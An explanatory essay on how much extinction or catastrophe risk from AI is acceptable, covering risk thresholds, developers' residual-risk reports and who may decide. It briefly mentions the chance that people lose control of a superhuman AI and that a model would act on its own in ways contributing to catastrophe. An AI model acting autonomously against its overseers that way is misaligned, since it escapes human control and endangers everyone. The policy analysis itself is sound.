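Few people have said how large a risk from AI they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did so in 2023, according to *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025). Aaronson called the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter" and put his own at 2 percent. He reasoned that many other things might destroy humanity and that AI might prevent them.

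Häggström won't say exactly what risk he would accept, only that it is far above one in 10^30 and far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release had an independent 2 percent chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The limit has to cover all of AI development, and someone has to divide it among companies that each want to release several models a year.

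The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to estimate the risk before anyone sets a limit on it. They would calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superhuman AI. It is named after Arthur Compton, who supposedly set a limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb test. Publishing the number would let everyone compare it with whatever limit they favored, but it would be hard to calculate for the same reasons that a low catastrophe rate is hard to demonstrate.

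Most technical work on limits concerns smaller disasters that people cause with AI's help. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use estimates of expected harm to decide which model abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to turn this approach into minimum standards that outsiders could check across companies.

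The researchers start with the number of attacks attempted each year, multiply it by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm a successful attack does, and subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. For example, if criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each success costs $10 million, and AI raises the success rate from 1 to 2 percent, AI adds $100 million of expected harm a year. They then adjust for how the company releases the model, because a model that anyone can download and modify may do more harm than one available only through the company's servers.

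The method is most useful for cyberattacks, because researchers have some data on their number and cost. Even there, the group described its inputs as illustrative, and the estimate it used for the yearly cost of cybercrime ranged from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, it found too little evidence to defend any minimum standard. For AI that automates AI research, it proposed watching for a jump in the speed of progress instead of estimating expected harm.

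Anterola and colleagues also found that companies' current rules are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's rule for cyberattacks refers to added expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what a model can do, so the same model might cross one company's line but not the other's. Anthropic dropped its cyberattack category in February 2026 without having set a threshold.

New laws in California and New York require companies to reduce "catastrophic" risks, but they define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A limit on probability that made sense for such an event would be far too loose for extinction. To have the same expected number of deaths, a disaster that killed eight billion people would have to be 160 million times less likely than one that killed 50.

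### What developers say about the remaining risk

Developers could make their risks much easier to compare with any of these limits by stating the risk that remains after all their precautions. Anthropic's reports come closest, but they describe this risk in words rather than numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a "very low but not negligible" risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe.

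METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that report and agreed with the rating, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence comes only after release, so it couldn't help anyone decide whether to release an AI that could kill everyone. In a review that May of another Anthropic report, METR found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

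Anthropic's August report, which raised the misalignment rating to "low", also disclosed a more powerful internal model that the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also admitted in the same report to running contractors' exchanges with its models without bioweapon filters for eleven months.

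Nobody can tell whether "low" means one in 100 or one in a million. A risk of one in 100 is below all of Jones's limits in the table above, while Russell would reject one in a million if it were a yearly risk. The move from "very low" to "low" does show outsiders that the assessed risk rose, which is more than many companies disclose.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. This is compatible with Anthropic's rating, which covered its own models at the time, while Hubinger was looking ten years ahead. Spread evenly, 10 percent in a decade is a little over 1 percent a year, about a million times Russell's limit. The full 10 percent is five times Aaronson's limit. It falls within Jones's limits only if AI greatly lengthens lives or if extra consumption keeps nearly all of its value as people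 get richer.

### Who may decide

Jones's models have a single planner who chooses for everyone, but real people would accept different levels of risk. By his reasoning, someone very poor has more to gain from growth and should accept a higher risk than someone rich. Bostrom adds that people who are old or seriously ill have little time to wait for a safer AI, whereas a healthy 20-year-old has more. Averaging the risks that all these people would accept could produce a limit that hardly any of them would choose.

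The company leaders now deciding would receive a large share of the money and fame from a successful AI but bear only their own small share of the harm from extinction. Jones therefore expects companies to take more risk than is good for society, and raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Binder worries that safer methods might tempt people who care only about their own survival to launch sooner, because their own interests would justify a bigger gamble than humanity as a whole should take.

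Giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his later essay, he suggests that companies should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could hold a worldwide vote, and a majority could still impose the risk on a minority that refused it.

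Polls give some idea of how Americans might vote. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These answers are evidence against going faster, but they don't show what chance of extinction people would accept for a cure for cancer, or whether they would still want to slow down if another country didn't.

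Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. A judge could rule on whether the companies broke those laws without deciding how much risk is acceptable. An order to stop would bind only the companies in the case, so its effect on the total risk would depend on what other developers did.
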